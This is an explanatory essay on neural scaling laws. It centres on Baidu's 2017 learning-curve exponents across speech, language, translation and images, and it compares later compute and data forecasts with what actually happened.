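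Choosing a power law can still leave its exponent very uncertain, as Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) show in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* with an example from the same Google collection. They fitted power laws with a floor to a network's error at up to 500 million images seen, including repeats. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40, each with its own floor, fitted the measurements almost equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 most accurately predicted the error at one to two billion images. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes 18 times the images with an exponent of 0.24 and fewer than six times with 0.40.

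### Larger image collections and flattening at both ends

Less than a year after the Google study, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook published *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018). They trained networks to predict the hashtags on 3.5 million to 3.5 billion Instagram images. To show the effect of this data more clearly, they then froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of images, and more steeply for larger networks.

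The line bent in two places. On ImageNet and on a test of bird species, the gains shrank as accuracy neared its ceiling. Between 1 and 3.5 billion images, they also shrank on harder tests with 5,000 and 9,000 categories, where accuracy did not appear to be near a ceiling. Mahajan and colleagues thought their networks were too small to make full use of billions of images. This may explain the second bend, but they did not show that it does.

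The test set's labels limit the accuracy a network can score on ImageNet. Mahajan and colleagues showed five people the networks' answers that had been scored as wrong, and counted an answer as correct if at least four accepted it. This raised the accuracy of a network trained on ImageNet alone from about 80% to 87.5%. More than a third of its errors were therefore answers that most people would accept, and more training data can't be relied on to remove them.

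In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) went up to 3 billion images and 2 billion parameters, using the Transformer architecture. They plotted the best error they could reach against compute, the amount of calculation spent on training. Over more than two tenfold steps the points fell on a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the curve flattened at both ends, and they fitted it with

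error = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c

where C is the compute. The constant c is the floor. The constant d flattens the other end, because even a model with no training at all can get some answers right by always naming the commonest category. Researchers still allow for this in 2025, for instance in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025).

Flattening at both ends also helps explain why a logarithm so often seemed to fit. It makes the plot of accuracy against the logarithm of the data size a stretched S, which is almost straight in the middle. Measurements that cover only the middle will show a nearly fixed gain in accuracy per doubling of the data.

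Here too, a small dataset limited the gain from a larger network, and a small network limited the gain from more data. Zhai and colleagues' smallest networks performed the same with 30 million training images as with 3 billion, while their largest still improved between 1 billion and 3 billion. A mid-sized network's ImageNet error stayed at or above 27% with 30 million images but fell to 19% with more.

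The largest test so far shows that the shape of the curve also depends on the task. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained networks on 1, 10 and 100 billion captioned pictures. Every network processed 100 billion examples, so the smaller sets were repeated. One test was ImageNet, and another was identifying where in the world a photograph of a household item came from. The last two rows of the table extrapolate from the first two results using each formula.

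| Pictures | Error, ImageNet | Error, place of origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29.6% | 64.6% |
| 10 billion | 25.6% | 59.1% |
| 100 billion, measured | 24.9% | 53.7% |
| 100 billion, logarithm | 21.6% | 53.6% |
| 100 billion, power law | 22.1% | 54.1% |

On ImageNet, both the logarithm and the power law predict errors that are too low, and Wang and colleagues estimated an error floor of about 23% for the largest collection. On the place-of-origin test, the error kept falling at nearly the same rate, probably because a larger collection includes more pictures of things that are rare on the web. The two formulas' forecasts for this test differ by only half a point, even across a hundredfold range of data.

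## December 2017: one method applied to four fields

The studies from 2014 to mid-2017 measured different things. Baidu's speech team varied the amount of data but kept the network the same size, the language-modelling groups mostly varied the network, and the translation and image groups reported scores that do not convert into a comparable exponent. In December 2017, Hestness and eight colleagues at Baidu published results from applying a single procedure to speech, language modelling, translation and image recognition. One of them, Gregory Diamos, had worked on both Deep Speech systems. They estimated that the experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

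### The procedure

For each field, the team chose networks that had recently set records on a data set so large that a hundredth or a thousandth of it would still be enough for useful experiments. They first reproduced each published result to check that their version of the network worked.

| Task | Training data | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | 4.5 million sentence pairs, about 130 million word pieces per language | LSTM network with attention |
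| Predicting words | One Billion Word Benchmark, 10,000 commonest words | LSTMs with 2 or 4 layers; recurrent highway network |
| Predicting characters | The same text, 98 symbols | Recurrent highway network |
| Naming the object in a picture | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | ResNets with 10 to 200 layers |
| Speech recognition | Baidu's 11,940 hours of English | Deep Speech 2; a network with attention |

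A recurrent highway network processes each word or character through several layers before moving on to the next. A ResNet is an image network with shortcuts that let signals bypass some layers. Attention gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter for the current piece of output.

The team then shuffled the data and took portions of increasing size, such as 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, each about twice as large as the last. Shuffling gave the small portions roughly the same mixture as the whole. For each task, the team scored all the models on one validation set that shared no examples with any portion. They counted only the data that the networks used. The character models, for example, cut off every sequence after 150 characters, so the remainder did not count towards the size of the training set.

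The team then removed regularization, which covers techniques such as dropout that discourage a network from memorising its training examples, to see how large a network each portion of data could support. Without regularization, a network that is too large overfits and one that is too small lacks capacity, so the best size lies in between. Some regularization remained. The translation networks kept a dropout rate of 20%, though tests without it gave similar exponents, and the image team still flipped its training pictures and altered their brightness, which also makes memorising harder.

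With the smallest portion of the training data, the researchers trained networks of many sizes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. For each larger portion, they estimated how much bigger the network should be, trained a random selection of networks near that size, and again kept the best. In most cases they also tried different batch sizes (the number of examples processed before each adjustment of the parameters) and learning rates (the size of each adjustment). They then joined the best results to form the best-fit learning curve.

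Hestness and colleagues reported only errors that were sums or plain averages over individual predictions, because they thought this mattered for getting predictable curves. For translation, they measured the share of word pieces that the network predicted wrongly and did not use BLEU, which compares whole sequences of words.

The method required a lot of computation because the team had to repeat the search at the largest sizes, where each run takes the most. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) called this amount of computation prohibitive. In their own experiments, they fixed in advance how a network should grow and kept all other settings the same.

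### The exponents

Every task's curve had a straight section on logarithmic axes, but the slopes differed greatly. The last two columns of the table are calculated from β alone and assume that the line continues.

| Task and network | Measure | β | Drop from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ResNet | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
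| Speech, Deep Speech 2 | Character error rate | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Speech, attention | Character error rate | 0.296 | 49% | 10 times |
| Translation, LSTM | Wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Characters, highway network | Loss | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Words, highway network | Loss | 0.070 | 15% | 20,000 times |
| Words, LSTM | Loss | 0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |

All of these exponents are smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that classical theory predicts. Hestness and colleagues suspected that the structure of each problem determines its exponent, and they asked theorists to explain the values.

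The figure of 36,000 for word models makes progress in language look almost hopeless, but it depends on the choice of loss as the measure. In 2019, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, published the constants of the 2017 curves. For the word models, the formula is

loss = 13.0·m^(−0.066)

with the loss in nats and m in words. At 768 million words, the size of the full training text, it gives a loss of 3.37, or a perplexity of 29. (Earlier records on the benchmark are not comparable, because they used a much larger vocabulary.) Thirty-three times as much text would lower the loss to about 2.68 and so halve the perplexity. Halving the loss itself would take about 28 trillion words and would mean a perplexity of 5.4. English may not be that predictable. For their 2019 projections, the Baidu researchers chose a target of 2.48 nats because it was close to estimates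 of the lowest loss possible.

The team scored the same image networks in three ways, and β differed with the measure. It was 0.309 for the share of wrong first guesses, 0.350 for the loss and 0.488 for top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the network's five best guesses. Halving the top-5 error would take about four times the data, while halving the error on first guesses would take about nine times. Much of the difference between fields in the table could therefore come from comparing character errors in speech with the loss in text. The character and word language models are easier to compare because both use the loss, but the character models trained on less text, from 0.01% to 4% of the benchmark, compared with 0.1% to 40% for the word models.

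The exponent also depends on the data set. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) reports on a ResNet trained on 900 to 9,000 pictures of plants. The error on first guesses fell with a β of 0.62, twice the value for ImageNet, so three times the data would halve it. The plant pictures were labelled automatically, while people labelled ImageNet by hand and got an estimated 5% of it wrong, which may explain some of the difference. The plant data also covered only a tenfold range. Still, the 0.309 measured for ResNets on ImageNet can't serve as a general figure for image recognition.

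### Why single networks had steeper exponents

In translation, the team also drew curves for two networks of fixed size, one with 17 million parameters and one with 48 million. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained each network several times on every portion of the data and used the median result. A power law with a floor matched both curves to within 0.6%. The exponents were 0.360 for the smaller network and 0.300 for the larger, both more than twice the 0.128 of the best-fit curve.

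The best-fit curve reaches lower errors than either network, but its exponent is not directly comparable with theirs. For a network of fixed size, β describes how fast the error approaches that network's own floor. The best-fit curve's formula has no floor, so its β describes how fast the whole error falls.

One can convert between them. If error = α·m^(−β) + c, the slope of the total error on logarithmic axes at any point is

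slope = β·(error − c)/error

so the exponent counts only for the share of the error that lies above the floor. Take a network with a β of 0.30, a floor of 24% and a current error of 40%. Only 16 of its 40 points can shrink, and the slope at that moment is 0.30·16/40, or 0.12. As the error gets closer to the floor, the slope goes to zero.

A best-fit curve avoids this flattening by switching to a larger network, with a lower floor, whenever the current one is no longer the best. If the available sizes are close enough together, the best-fit curve touches each network's curve at the amount of data where that network is best, and the two have the same slope there. Given the published exponents, equal slopes imply that 36% of the smaller network's error and 43% of the larger one's lay above their floors at these points. More text could not remove the rest, around 60%, but a larger network might.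 This estimate is rough because it assumes that both fits hold exactly.

A company that has to fit its translator into a phone should use the curve for a fixed size, which falls quickly and then flattens. A company that can enlarge the network along with the data should use the best-fit curve. The larger exponents, 0.30 and 0.36, don't confirm the classical 0.5, even though Hestness and colleagues copied the theory's conditions as closely as they could, with a fixed network and classification error as the measure. They noted that they couldn't control how the data was distributed or ensure that the network could represent a perfect translation rule.

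With speech, too, error levelled off for the two small networks at about 170 and 860 hours of audio, while for larger networks it kept falling along the trend.

### How fast the networks had to grow

The best model size for each portion of data, found in the same search, also followed a power law. Hestness and colleagues had expected its exponent to be between 0.5 and 1. With an exponent above 1, the number of parameters needed per example would grow with the dataset, and one could simply store the data instead. The exponents for translation and speech appear only in their 2019 paper.

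| Task and network | β_p | Growth in parameters for 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, attention | 0.54 | 3.5 times |
| Images, ResNet | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Translation, LSTM | 0.68 | 4.8 times |
| Words, 2-layer LSTM and highway network | 0.69 | 4.9 times |
| Words, 4-layer LSTM | 0.78 | 6.0 times |
| Characters, trained with SGD | 0.78 | 6.0 times |
| Characters, trained with Adam | 0.92 | 8.3 times |

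SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam are optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. SGD applies one learning rate to all parameters, while Adam adapts the step size for each one.

"Best-fitting size" here means the model size that gives the lowest validation error on a given amount of data when little besides size limits overfitting. Regularization can change that size a great deal, as Zaremba and colleagues had shown with dropout on the Penn Treebank, so a team can't use the Baidu exponents to decide how large a regularized network should be. The exponents also don't show which size gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of computing, a question researchers took up later.

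The speech value is the least certain. The team tried only widely spaced model sizes and warned that the size results were less meaningful than those for text or images. The two plateaus suggest a higher exponent. The network with 3.5 times the parameters kept improving until it had five times as much audio, which corresponds to a β_p of 0.78. But a plateau marks where a network stops improving with more data, and a larger network usually has lower error well before that point, so the two exponents can differ.

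Together, the two exponents give a rough estimate of how much more computation is needed to reduce error. The computation for one pass through the data is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples. Halving the error in speech recognition takes 10 times the data and 3.5 times the parameters, or about 35 times the computation. In translation, it takes 225 times the data and 40 times the parameters, or about 9,000 times the computation.

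### Same slope, different height

Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture or optimizer lowers the whole curve but leaves its slope unchanged. In the formula, such improvements change α, while the task determines β. Baidu Research presented this as the most surprising result in its announcement, which *ETF Trends* republished.

The evidence comes from a handful of comparisons. In word prediction, a two-layer LSTM, a four-layer LSTM and a highway network followed nearly parallel lines, and the four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% worse than the two-layer one at every amount of data. In character prediction, the highway network had a β of 0.0936 with SGD and 0.0954 with Adam, and Adam lowered the loss by about 5% throughout. In speech recognition, Deep Speech 2 and the attention network had almost the same β, although only Deep Speech 2 assumes that its outputs for different slices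 of sound are independent of one another given the audio.

The speech comparison is the most convincing of these because the exponents are so close despite very different designs. The exponents reported for the word comparison are inconsistent. The text of the 2017 paper gives a common exponent of 0.0656 and a margin of 1%, but its summary table lists 0.066 for the LSTM and 0.070 for the highway network, a difference of 6%. The paper does not explain the mismatch. Over the measured range, a 6% difference in the exponent would change the loss by only about 2%, so the two lines would look parallel on a plot either way.

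The other two fields provide little evidence on architecture. The team tested one kind of translation network, with and without dropout, and one family of image networks, which varied in depth and width. All the text models were recurrent networks rather than Transformers. The two designs for predicting words had almost the same loss, and comparing a weak architecture with a strong one would have been a harder test of the claim. Later studies made such comparisons, including *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares an LSTM with Transformers.

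The choice of optimizer affected the best model size as well as the height of the curve. The character networks trained with Adam needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters as those trained with SGD, and their best size grew faster with the amount of data. Adam reached a 5% lower loss, but its larger networks required considerably more memory and computation.

In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) misreported the claim as architecture shifting only the irreducible loss, which is the floor c. A change in c would have a relatively larger effect as the error falls. The Baidu team measured a change in α, which lowers the error by the same percentage everywhere on the straight section.

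If the claim is right, the value of a better design depends on the slope. The amount of data that would bring the same benefit as a given cut in error is

equivalent increase in data = (old error/new error)^(1/β)

Lowering the character models' loss by 5% takes 1.7 times as much data. In speech, the same percentage reduction takes only 1.2 times as much, because error falls faster as data grows. For language, a small improvement in design therefore saves a great deal of text. This is also an argument for improving designs, although the result is sometimes read as an argument for collecting data instead.

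### Ranking designs on small data

If two designs have parallel error curves, the one that is ahead on a small data set will be ahead by the same percentage on a large one. Researchers could therefore test many designs on small data sets, which takes less computation, and scale up only the best. In March 2018, Adrian Colyer summarised the work of Hestness and colleagues on a blog read by software practitioners. He called this strategy "search then scale" and compared it to a company looking for a product people want before it expands.

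Hestness and colleagues inferred from the parallel lines that such exploration "should be feasible", but they did not test the proposal separately. They compared only two or three designs per task, and didn't, for instance, rank ten designs on 1% of the data and check whether the order held on all of it.

How safe the inference is depends on how equal the slopes really are. Suppose that two word models have exponents of 0.066 and 0.070, as in the summary table, and that the one with the shallower slope starts with a loss 1% lower. The gap closes when the data has grown by a factor of

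1.01^(1/0.004) ≈ 12

so the ranking reverses after a twelvefold increase. If the lead were 5%, it would last until the data had grown about 200,000 times. A small test can thus identify a design that is much better, but can't settle a close contest unless the slopes agree far more exactly than anyone had measured.

Before the Baidu study, researchers had also seen rankings reverse as the data grew, among Banko and Brill's methods, between Deep Speech and a conventional recogniser, and between Koehn and Knowles's neural and phrase-based translators. These cases don't directly contradict the Baidu claim, because they compared different kinds of system, often with fixed sizes or settings, while the claim concerns deep networks with size and settings chosen afresh for each amount of data. They do show how much depends on that condition, which a team doesn't meet if it compares two designs at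 one size each, with settings left over from another project.

Even with a careful search, the small data set has to be large enough to lie on the straight part of the curve, and this is hard to check. The team described "accuracy cliffs", where networks with badly chosen settings or starting values sometimes did no better than guessing on amounts of data from which a well-tuned network learned easily. A good design could therefore fail a small test only because its settings or starting values were poor. The team left how to choose a large enough data set to future work.

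### Drift at the largest sizes

In the first experiments in every field, errors on the largest portions of the data tended to lie above the straight-line trend. The word models began to drift from the line at 10% of the benchmark and the character models at 2%. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks were training badly, and searched more thoroughly for better settings. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap, and the retuned word models ended up on the line or just above it. In its announcement on *ETF Trends*, the company also said that such a search "often closes the gap".

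"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" recommended comparing large training runs with the curve from smaller ones as a general method for finding faults. Without the curve, an engineer cannot tell that a result is worse than it should be. If a large run does worse than the curve predicts, the cause may be the settings, the size of the network or the data, and it is worth looking for.

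However, the retuned points are weaker evidence for the power law than the others, because the team searched harder when a result lay above the line. Networks really achieved every error the team reported, but the uneven search could make the curve look straighter than equal effort everywhere would have done. More tuning on the small portions might have lowered the errors there and made the line shallower, and more tuning on the large ones might have made it steeper. Viering and Loog point out that the power law appears only after significant tuning of the settings and the model size for each amount of data.

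In translation, the exponent β is partly a projection. The networks trained on the largest portions of the data had already deviated from the trend, so the team wrote that β "would be approximately" 0.128 if the trend were extended. In speech, Deep Speech 2's error drifted above the trend line on large amounts of audio. The attention network was easier to train, and its error drifted less.

On the largest portions of every data set, the team ran into computing limits, most often because the network no longer fit in a GPU's memory. The longest runs took six weeks. The team thought that splitting a network across several processors would often solve the memory problem, but this would have required substantial changes to their software.

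### Narrow ranges and missing floors

The word and character models each covered a 400-fold range of data. The nominal range for images was 800-fold, from 1 to 800 pictures per category, but up to about 25 pictures per category the networks did little better than guess. That leaves at most a 32-fold range for the power law, and the real range was probably shorter. With the constants from 2019, the formula for images is

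error = 15.0·m^(−0.309)

and at 25,000 pictures, or 25 per category, it gives an error of 66%. The networks were still close to 99.9% there. The true curve must therefore have dropped steeply to reach the line, and the straight part can only have begun after that.

As Viering and Loog noted in their review, Hestness and colleagues did not compare the power law with any other formula or report a measure of how well it fitted. They also didn't say how they had calculated the exponents, so the plant researchers assumed it was by an ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithms and did the same. Such gaps are common. In the survey by Li and colleagues, only 28 of 51 papers described how they had fitted their curves.

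The most important omission is the error floor. The team included one for the single translation networks but not for the best-fit curves, none of which had visibly reached irreducible error. But a floor affects a curve's slope long before the curve becomes flat, as the slope formula shows.

The word models make a good test case because their exponent is so small. The table compares a logarithm, the published power law, and a power law with an assumed floor of 2 nats. All three curves pass through the losses that the published formula gives at the two ends of the measured range.

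| Words of training text | Logarithm | Power law, β = 0.066 | Floor of 2 nats, β = 0.124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 million | 5.32 | 5.32 | 5.32 |
| 15 million | 4.45 | 4.36 | 4.29 |
| 307 million | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| 31 billion | 2.24 | 2.64 | 2.89 |

In the middle of the range, the logarithm lies 2% above the power law and the curve with a floor lies 1.7% below it. A straight line drawn between the points instead of through the ends would stay within 1% of the curve with a floor across the range. The published margin of 1% applies to the exponents and doesn't show whether the individual points were precise enough to reveal such a bend. A floor would also make points drift above the line at the largest sizes. Retuning removed much of this drift, so at least that part had another cause, but some retuned models still lay slightly above the line.

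The assumed floor nearly doubles the exponent, from 0.066 to 0.124. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that, in practice, leaving out the irreducible loss can easily reduce an exponent to less than half its correct value. When the paper fitted floors to small Transformers of fixed size trained on text, the data exponents were about 0.5. That figure should be compared with the 0.30 and 0.36 of the single translation networks, not with the best-fit 0.066.

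Adding a floor to the Baidu fits would have made their exponents harder to compare. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, tested how stable such fits are. They took an image network's results at four training set sizes, varied them within the normal scatter between runs, and fitted the curve 100 times. The predicted error at the full size of the data hardly changed, but the fitted floor varied widely. A higher floor with a larger exponent can match the same points as a lower floor with a smaller one, so they concluded that neither number can be compared between curves on its own. An exponent from a fit without a floor is more stable and easier to compare, but it describes the slope only over the measured range. The 2017 curves fitted that range well, but for the word models, the predicted loss with a hundred times more text would be 2.6 or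 2.9 nats depending on the floor assumed.

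## 2019 to 2020: forecasts made from the curves, and what happened

A fitted learning curve can be used to calculate how much data is needed to reach a chosen error. In 2019, three of the Baidu researchers, Joel Hestness, Newsha Ardalani and Gregory Diamos, did this with the 2017 curves to tell hardware designers what machines deep learning would need. A year later, a group led by Neil Thompson at MIT made a gloomier forecast from published results.

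### From a target error to a training time

Hestness and colleagues first chose a target for each task, using the opinions of deep-learning experts and published estimates of irreducible error. For word prediction, the target was a loss of 2.48 nats per word, a perplexity of 12. They started from a loss of 3.37 nats, a perplexity of 29, achieved with 768 million words of text.

They then solved the learning curve for the data. The formula has no floor, so α cancels:

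data multiple = (current error/target error)^(1/β) = (3.37/2.48)^(1/0.066) ≈ 104

They rounded this to 100, which makes 77 billion words. The curve for model size then gives the number of parameters:

parameter multiple = (data multiple)^(β_p) = 100^0.68 ≈ 23

Their curve assigns about 1 billion parameters to the original text, so the larger text calls for 23.8 billion.

The last step was to convert the projected network's size into training time. They profiled real training runs and found that the arithmetic per training example grows in proportion to the number of parameters. One training step of the projected network, on a batch of 128 examples, would take 1,444 trillion operations. They assumed an accelerator (a chip built for such calculations) similar to Nvidia's V100, which can do 15.67 trillion operations a second and in practice reaches at most 80% of that. At that rate, a step takes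 1,444/(0.8·15.67), or about 115 seconds, and one pass through the text takes 31,000 days, or about 84 years.

The network would also need 272 gigabytes of memory, while the chip had 32. Hestness and colleagues outlined a way around both limits. A more efficient LSTM design would cut the computation by a factor of nearly 12, and spreading it over 2,048 chips would bring one pass down to 7.2 days, although the chips would use only about 15% of their capacity.

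### The other four targets

| Task | Error, start and target | Data multiple | Projected data | Projected parameters | One pass on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1.30 to 0.70 bits per character | 971 | 3.4 trillion characters | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% to 12% of word pieces wrong | 750 | 97 billion word pieces | 18.9 billion | 44 years |
| Speech | 9.5% to 4% of characters wrong | 33 | 14 billion characters | 727 million | 93 days |
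| Images | 19.4% to 5% of first guesses wrong | 81 | 103 million images | 732 million | 84 days |

The data multiples in two of these rows don't match the constants printed beside them. The speech constants give a multiple of about 19, not 33, and the paper does not explain the difference. The character exponent of 0.092 gives 836, not 971. An exponent of 0.090 would give 971, so rounding may account for that gap.

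The two language forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. The benchmark text has about 5.1 characters per word, so the character models' target of 0.70 bits per character is roughly 2.5 nats per word, nearly the same as the word models' target. Yet the word forecast requires 77 billion words, or about 390 billion characters, while the character forecast requires 3.4 trillion characters, almost nine times as many. The word models had an easier task because their vocabulary was only 10,000 words, but that does not obviously explain a ninefold difference.

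A further difficulty is that the language targets lie near the estimated lowest loss for English, where a straight line is least reliable.

### A forecast from published results

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) ran no training experiments for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They went through 1,058 papers on five kinds of task and noted each model's error and, where the paper gave enough detail, the computation behind it. On ImageNet they plotted error against computation on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line with a slope of −0.11. Turned around, this reads

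computation ∝ (1/error)^9

because 1/0.11 is about 9. Halving the error then takes 2^9, or 512, times the computation. The 95% confidence interval for the power ran from 7 to 13.9, and computation explained 43% of the variation in error.

They compared this with a theoretical minimum exponent of 4. Even at the classical β of 0.5, making the error k times smaller takes k² times as much data, and if the network has to grow in step with the data, computation grows by a factor of k⁴.

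The Baidu curves for images imply a power of about 5, since computation grows with data to the power 1.57 and error falls with data to the power 0.309. Halving the error would then take 34 times the computation, compared with 512 times in the estimate by Thompson and colleagues. The two methods were very different. The Baidu team tuned one family of networks, while Thompson and colleagues compared models that differed in design, year and training data, and not all of the models' developers had tried to limit computation.

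Few papers on the other tasks reported the number of operations, so the team estimated it from the number of processors, their speed and the training time. Using this measure, the team found an exponent of about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering, and around 50 for translation, locating objects in pictures and finding names in text.

The best ImageNet error at the time was 11.5%. Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times more computation and cost about $100 billion, and that reaching 1% would cost $10²⁰. Reducing question-answering error from 4.6% to 2% looked affordable by comparison, at about $10 million. In a brief on the same study, they called progress along current lines "economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable".

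The hundred-thousandfold increase matches the second, less precise fit, not the ninth power. Going from 11.5% to 5% makes the error 2.3 times smaller, and 2.3^14 is about 116,000, while 2.3^9 is only about 1,800. With the ninth power and the same starting cost of about $1 million, reaching 5% would cost about $2 billion. Thompson and colleagues also tried a formula in which computation grows exponentially as error falls. They judged that it fitted about as well, and with it, reaching 5% would cost $10¹⁹.

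Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. In their magazine article *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), they explained that researchers would either find more efficient methods or see progress languish. Their forecast was therefore conditional, which makes it harder to refute.

### The computing power arrived

Within about a year, OpenAI had trained a language model that exceeded the size and amount of text that Hestness and colleagues had projected for word models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a Transformer with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. That is seven times the projected parameters and nearly four times the projected text, counting each token as a word. OpenAI trained it on V100 chips, the same kind that the Baidu team had assumed. GPT-3 also had more parameters than the team had projected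 for character models, but its training text was less than half of the projected 3.4 trillion characters.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues examined 123 notable systems and found that training computation had doubled about every six months since 2010. The computation used to train the largest models rose from 4·10²¹ operations in late 2015 to 8·10²³ in early 2022. The 10²⁸ operations that Thompson and colleagues projected for a 5% error on ImageNet were still more than 10,000 times the early 2022 figure.

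Speech and image datasets also grew larger than projected. If the projected 14 billion characters of speech correspond to 33 times Baidu's 11,940 hours, the projection was about 390,000 hours. OpenAI trained Whisper on 681,000 hours in 2022. Google had 300 million loosely labelled images by 2017, and Zhai and colleagues used 3 billion in 2021.

Developers did not keep to the ratio of data to parameters in Baidu's projections. Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta released in 2024, has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. For word models, that is more than a hundred times the projected text and about a twentieth of the projected parameters.

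Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would continue to depend on more computation and that costs would rise. They estimated that training GPT-3 cost more than $4 million. But computation did not limit progress as soon as they expected, at least in language models, where loss has fallen faster since early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain's calculations.

### Lower error by other routes

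The Baidu forecasts were for the networks of 2017 trained on more data of the same kind. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, researchers made progress with a new architecture instead. *GNN-LM* (2021) lists a perplexity of 21.8 for Transformer-XL, which has 0.8 billion parameters. Jozefowicz and colleagues' best single LSTM had reached 30.0 with the same training text. The loss therefore fell from 3.40 to 3.08 nats. With an exponent of 0.066, an LSTM would have needed about 4.5 times as much text to improve as much. *H-Transformer-1D* (2021) reported an even lower perplexity with a model about a fifth the size of Transformer-XL.

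The Baidu models used a much smaller vocabulary, so these results do not show how close a Transformer would come to the target of 12. OpenAI left the benchmark out of its GPT-3 evaluation because a large part of it was in the model's training data. GPT-3 did lower the best perplexity on the much older Penn Treebank, from 35.8 to 20.5, among models not trained on that corpus.

The projection for character-level language models was that they would need 146 billion parameters to reach 0.70 bits per character. A much smaller model came very close. *LLMZip* (2023) used LLaMA-7B, a Transformer from Meta with 7 billion parameters, to compress text8, a standard sample of Wikipedia text, to 0.71 bits per character. A leading conventional compressor needed 1.2.

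However, text8 contains only lower-case letters and spaces, which makes it easier to predict than the Baidu team's text, which has 98 symbols. LLaMA had probably also seen much of Wikipedia in training, and a model may compress text better if it has seen it before. *Llamazip* (2025) presents evidence that how well a model compresses a document can reveal whether the document was in its training data. On a separate book, the LLMZip team measured 0.84 bits.

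In image recognition, by contrast, researchers had the resources but the error stayed above the target. Thompson and colleagues started from an error of 11.5%, achieved by Noisy Student, a Google network with 480 million parameters that learned from ImageNet's labels and 300 million unlabelled pictures. A year later, Zhai and colleagues reached about 9.5% with 2 billion parameters and up to 3 billion pictures. Extending the Baidu line to 3 billion images gives an error of 1.8%, which is far too low, although the comparison is imperfect because the extra pictures were not hand-labelled ImageNet examples.

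### Targets without a fixed meaning

The target may explain part of that miss. Hestness and colleagues set it at 5% error on first guesses, but an estimated 5% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so even a flawless network might score around 5%, which may put the target out of reach. They took the figure from the paper on the ImageNet competition, whose well-known human error rate of about 5% is a top-5 error, a much looser measure. By that measure, the target had long since been met, and Noisy Student had already reached 1.3% in 2020.

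The translation target has a similar weakness. The Baidu paper gives no source for its target of 12% of word pieces wrong, and even an excellent translator would often choose different words from the reference translation. The same problem affects Thompson and colleagues' targets of 30% and 10%, which treat 100 minus the BLEU score as an error rate.

Human performance is a poor guide to the lowest possible loss on language. A widely circulated estimate puts human perplexity on the One Billion Word Benchmark at 12, but Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced it to a curve fitted to ratings of machine-written sentences and extended far beyond the data. In their experiment, 60 people guessed the next token of web text and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million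 parameters beat every participant.

The lowest possible loss on English text is also uncertain. The usual figure, from Claude Shannon's guessing experiments around 1950, is about 1 bit per character, which is above the Baidu target. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar value from a large language model's predictions of 925 Reddit stories. It also reports that children's stories are more predictable than the Reddit stories, and that poetry is less predictable.

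The figure also depends on how much text comes before the character. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) gave several models longer and longer passages of web text. The bits per character kept falling out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. The One Billion Word Benchmark lacks this long context because its sentences are shuffled, and 95% of those in the training text are shorter than 256 bytes, according to *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019). Models might therefore be unable to reach 0.70 bits per character on that benchmark but able to go below it on long documents.

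### Why small exponents make forecasts fragile

Even with a perfectly defined target, the word forecast would be uncertain because of the way β enters it. Taking logarithms of the data formula gives

ln(data multiple) = ln(current error/target error)/β

An error in β shifts the logarithm of the answer, so it multiplies the answer by some factor. The next table shows the effect of raising or lowering β by 0.01 for word models and for images, with the targets fixed.

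| Change in β | Word models | Data multiple | Images | Data multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.056 | 239 | 0.299 | 93 |
| None | 0.066 | 104 | 0.309 | 81 |
| +0.01 | 0.076 | 57 | 0.319 | 70 |

For word models, raising the exponent from 0.066 to 0.076 cuts the required text from 80 billion words to 43 billion. The network would also be smaller, so the computation falls by nearly two thirds. With the exponent of 0.070 measured for highway networks in 2017, the training text would have to grow 80-fold. For image models, changing the exponent by 0.01 makes little difference.

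A small error in the target loss also produces a large error in the predicted data requirement. For word models, lowering the target loss by 5% roughly doubles the text needed, since 1.05^(1/0.066) is about 2.1.

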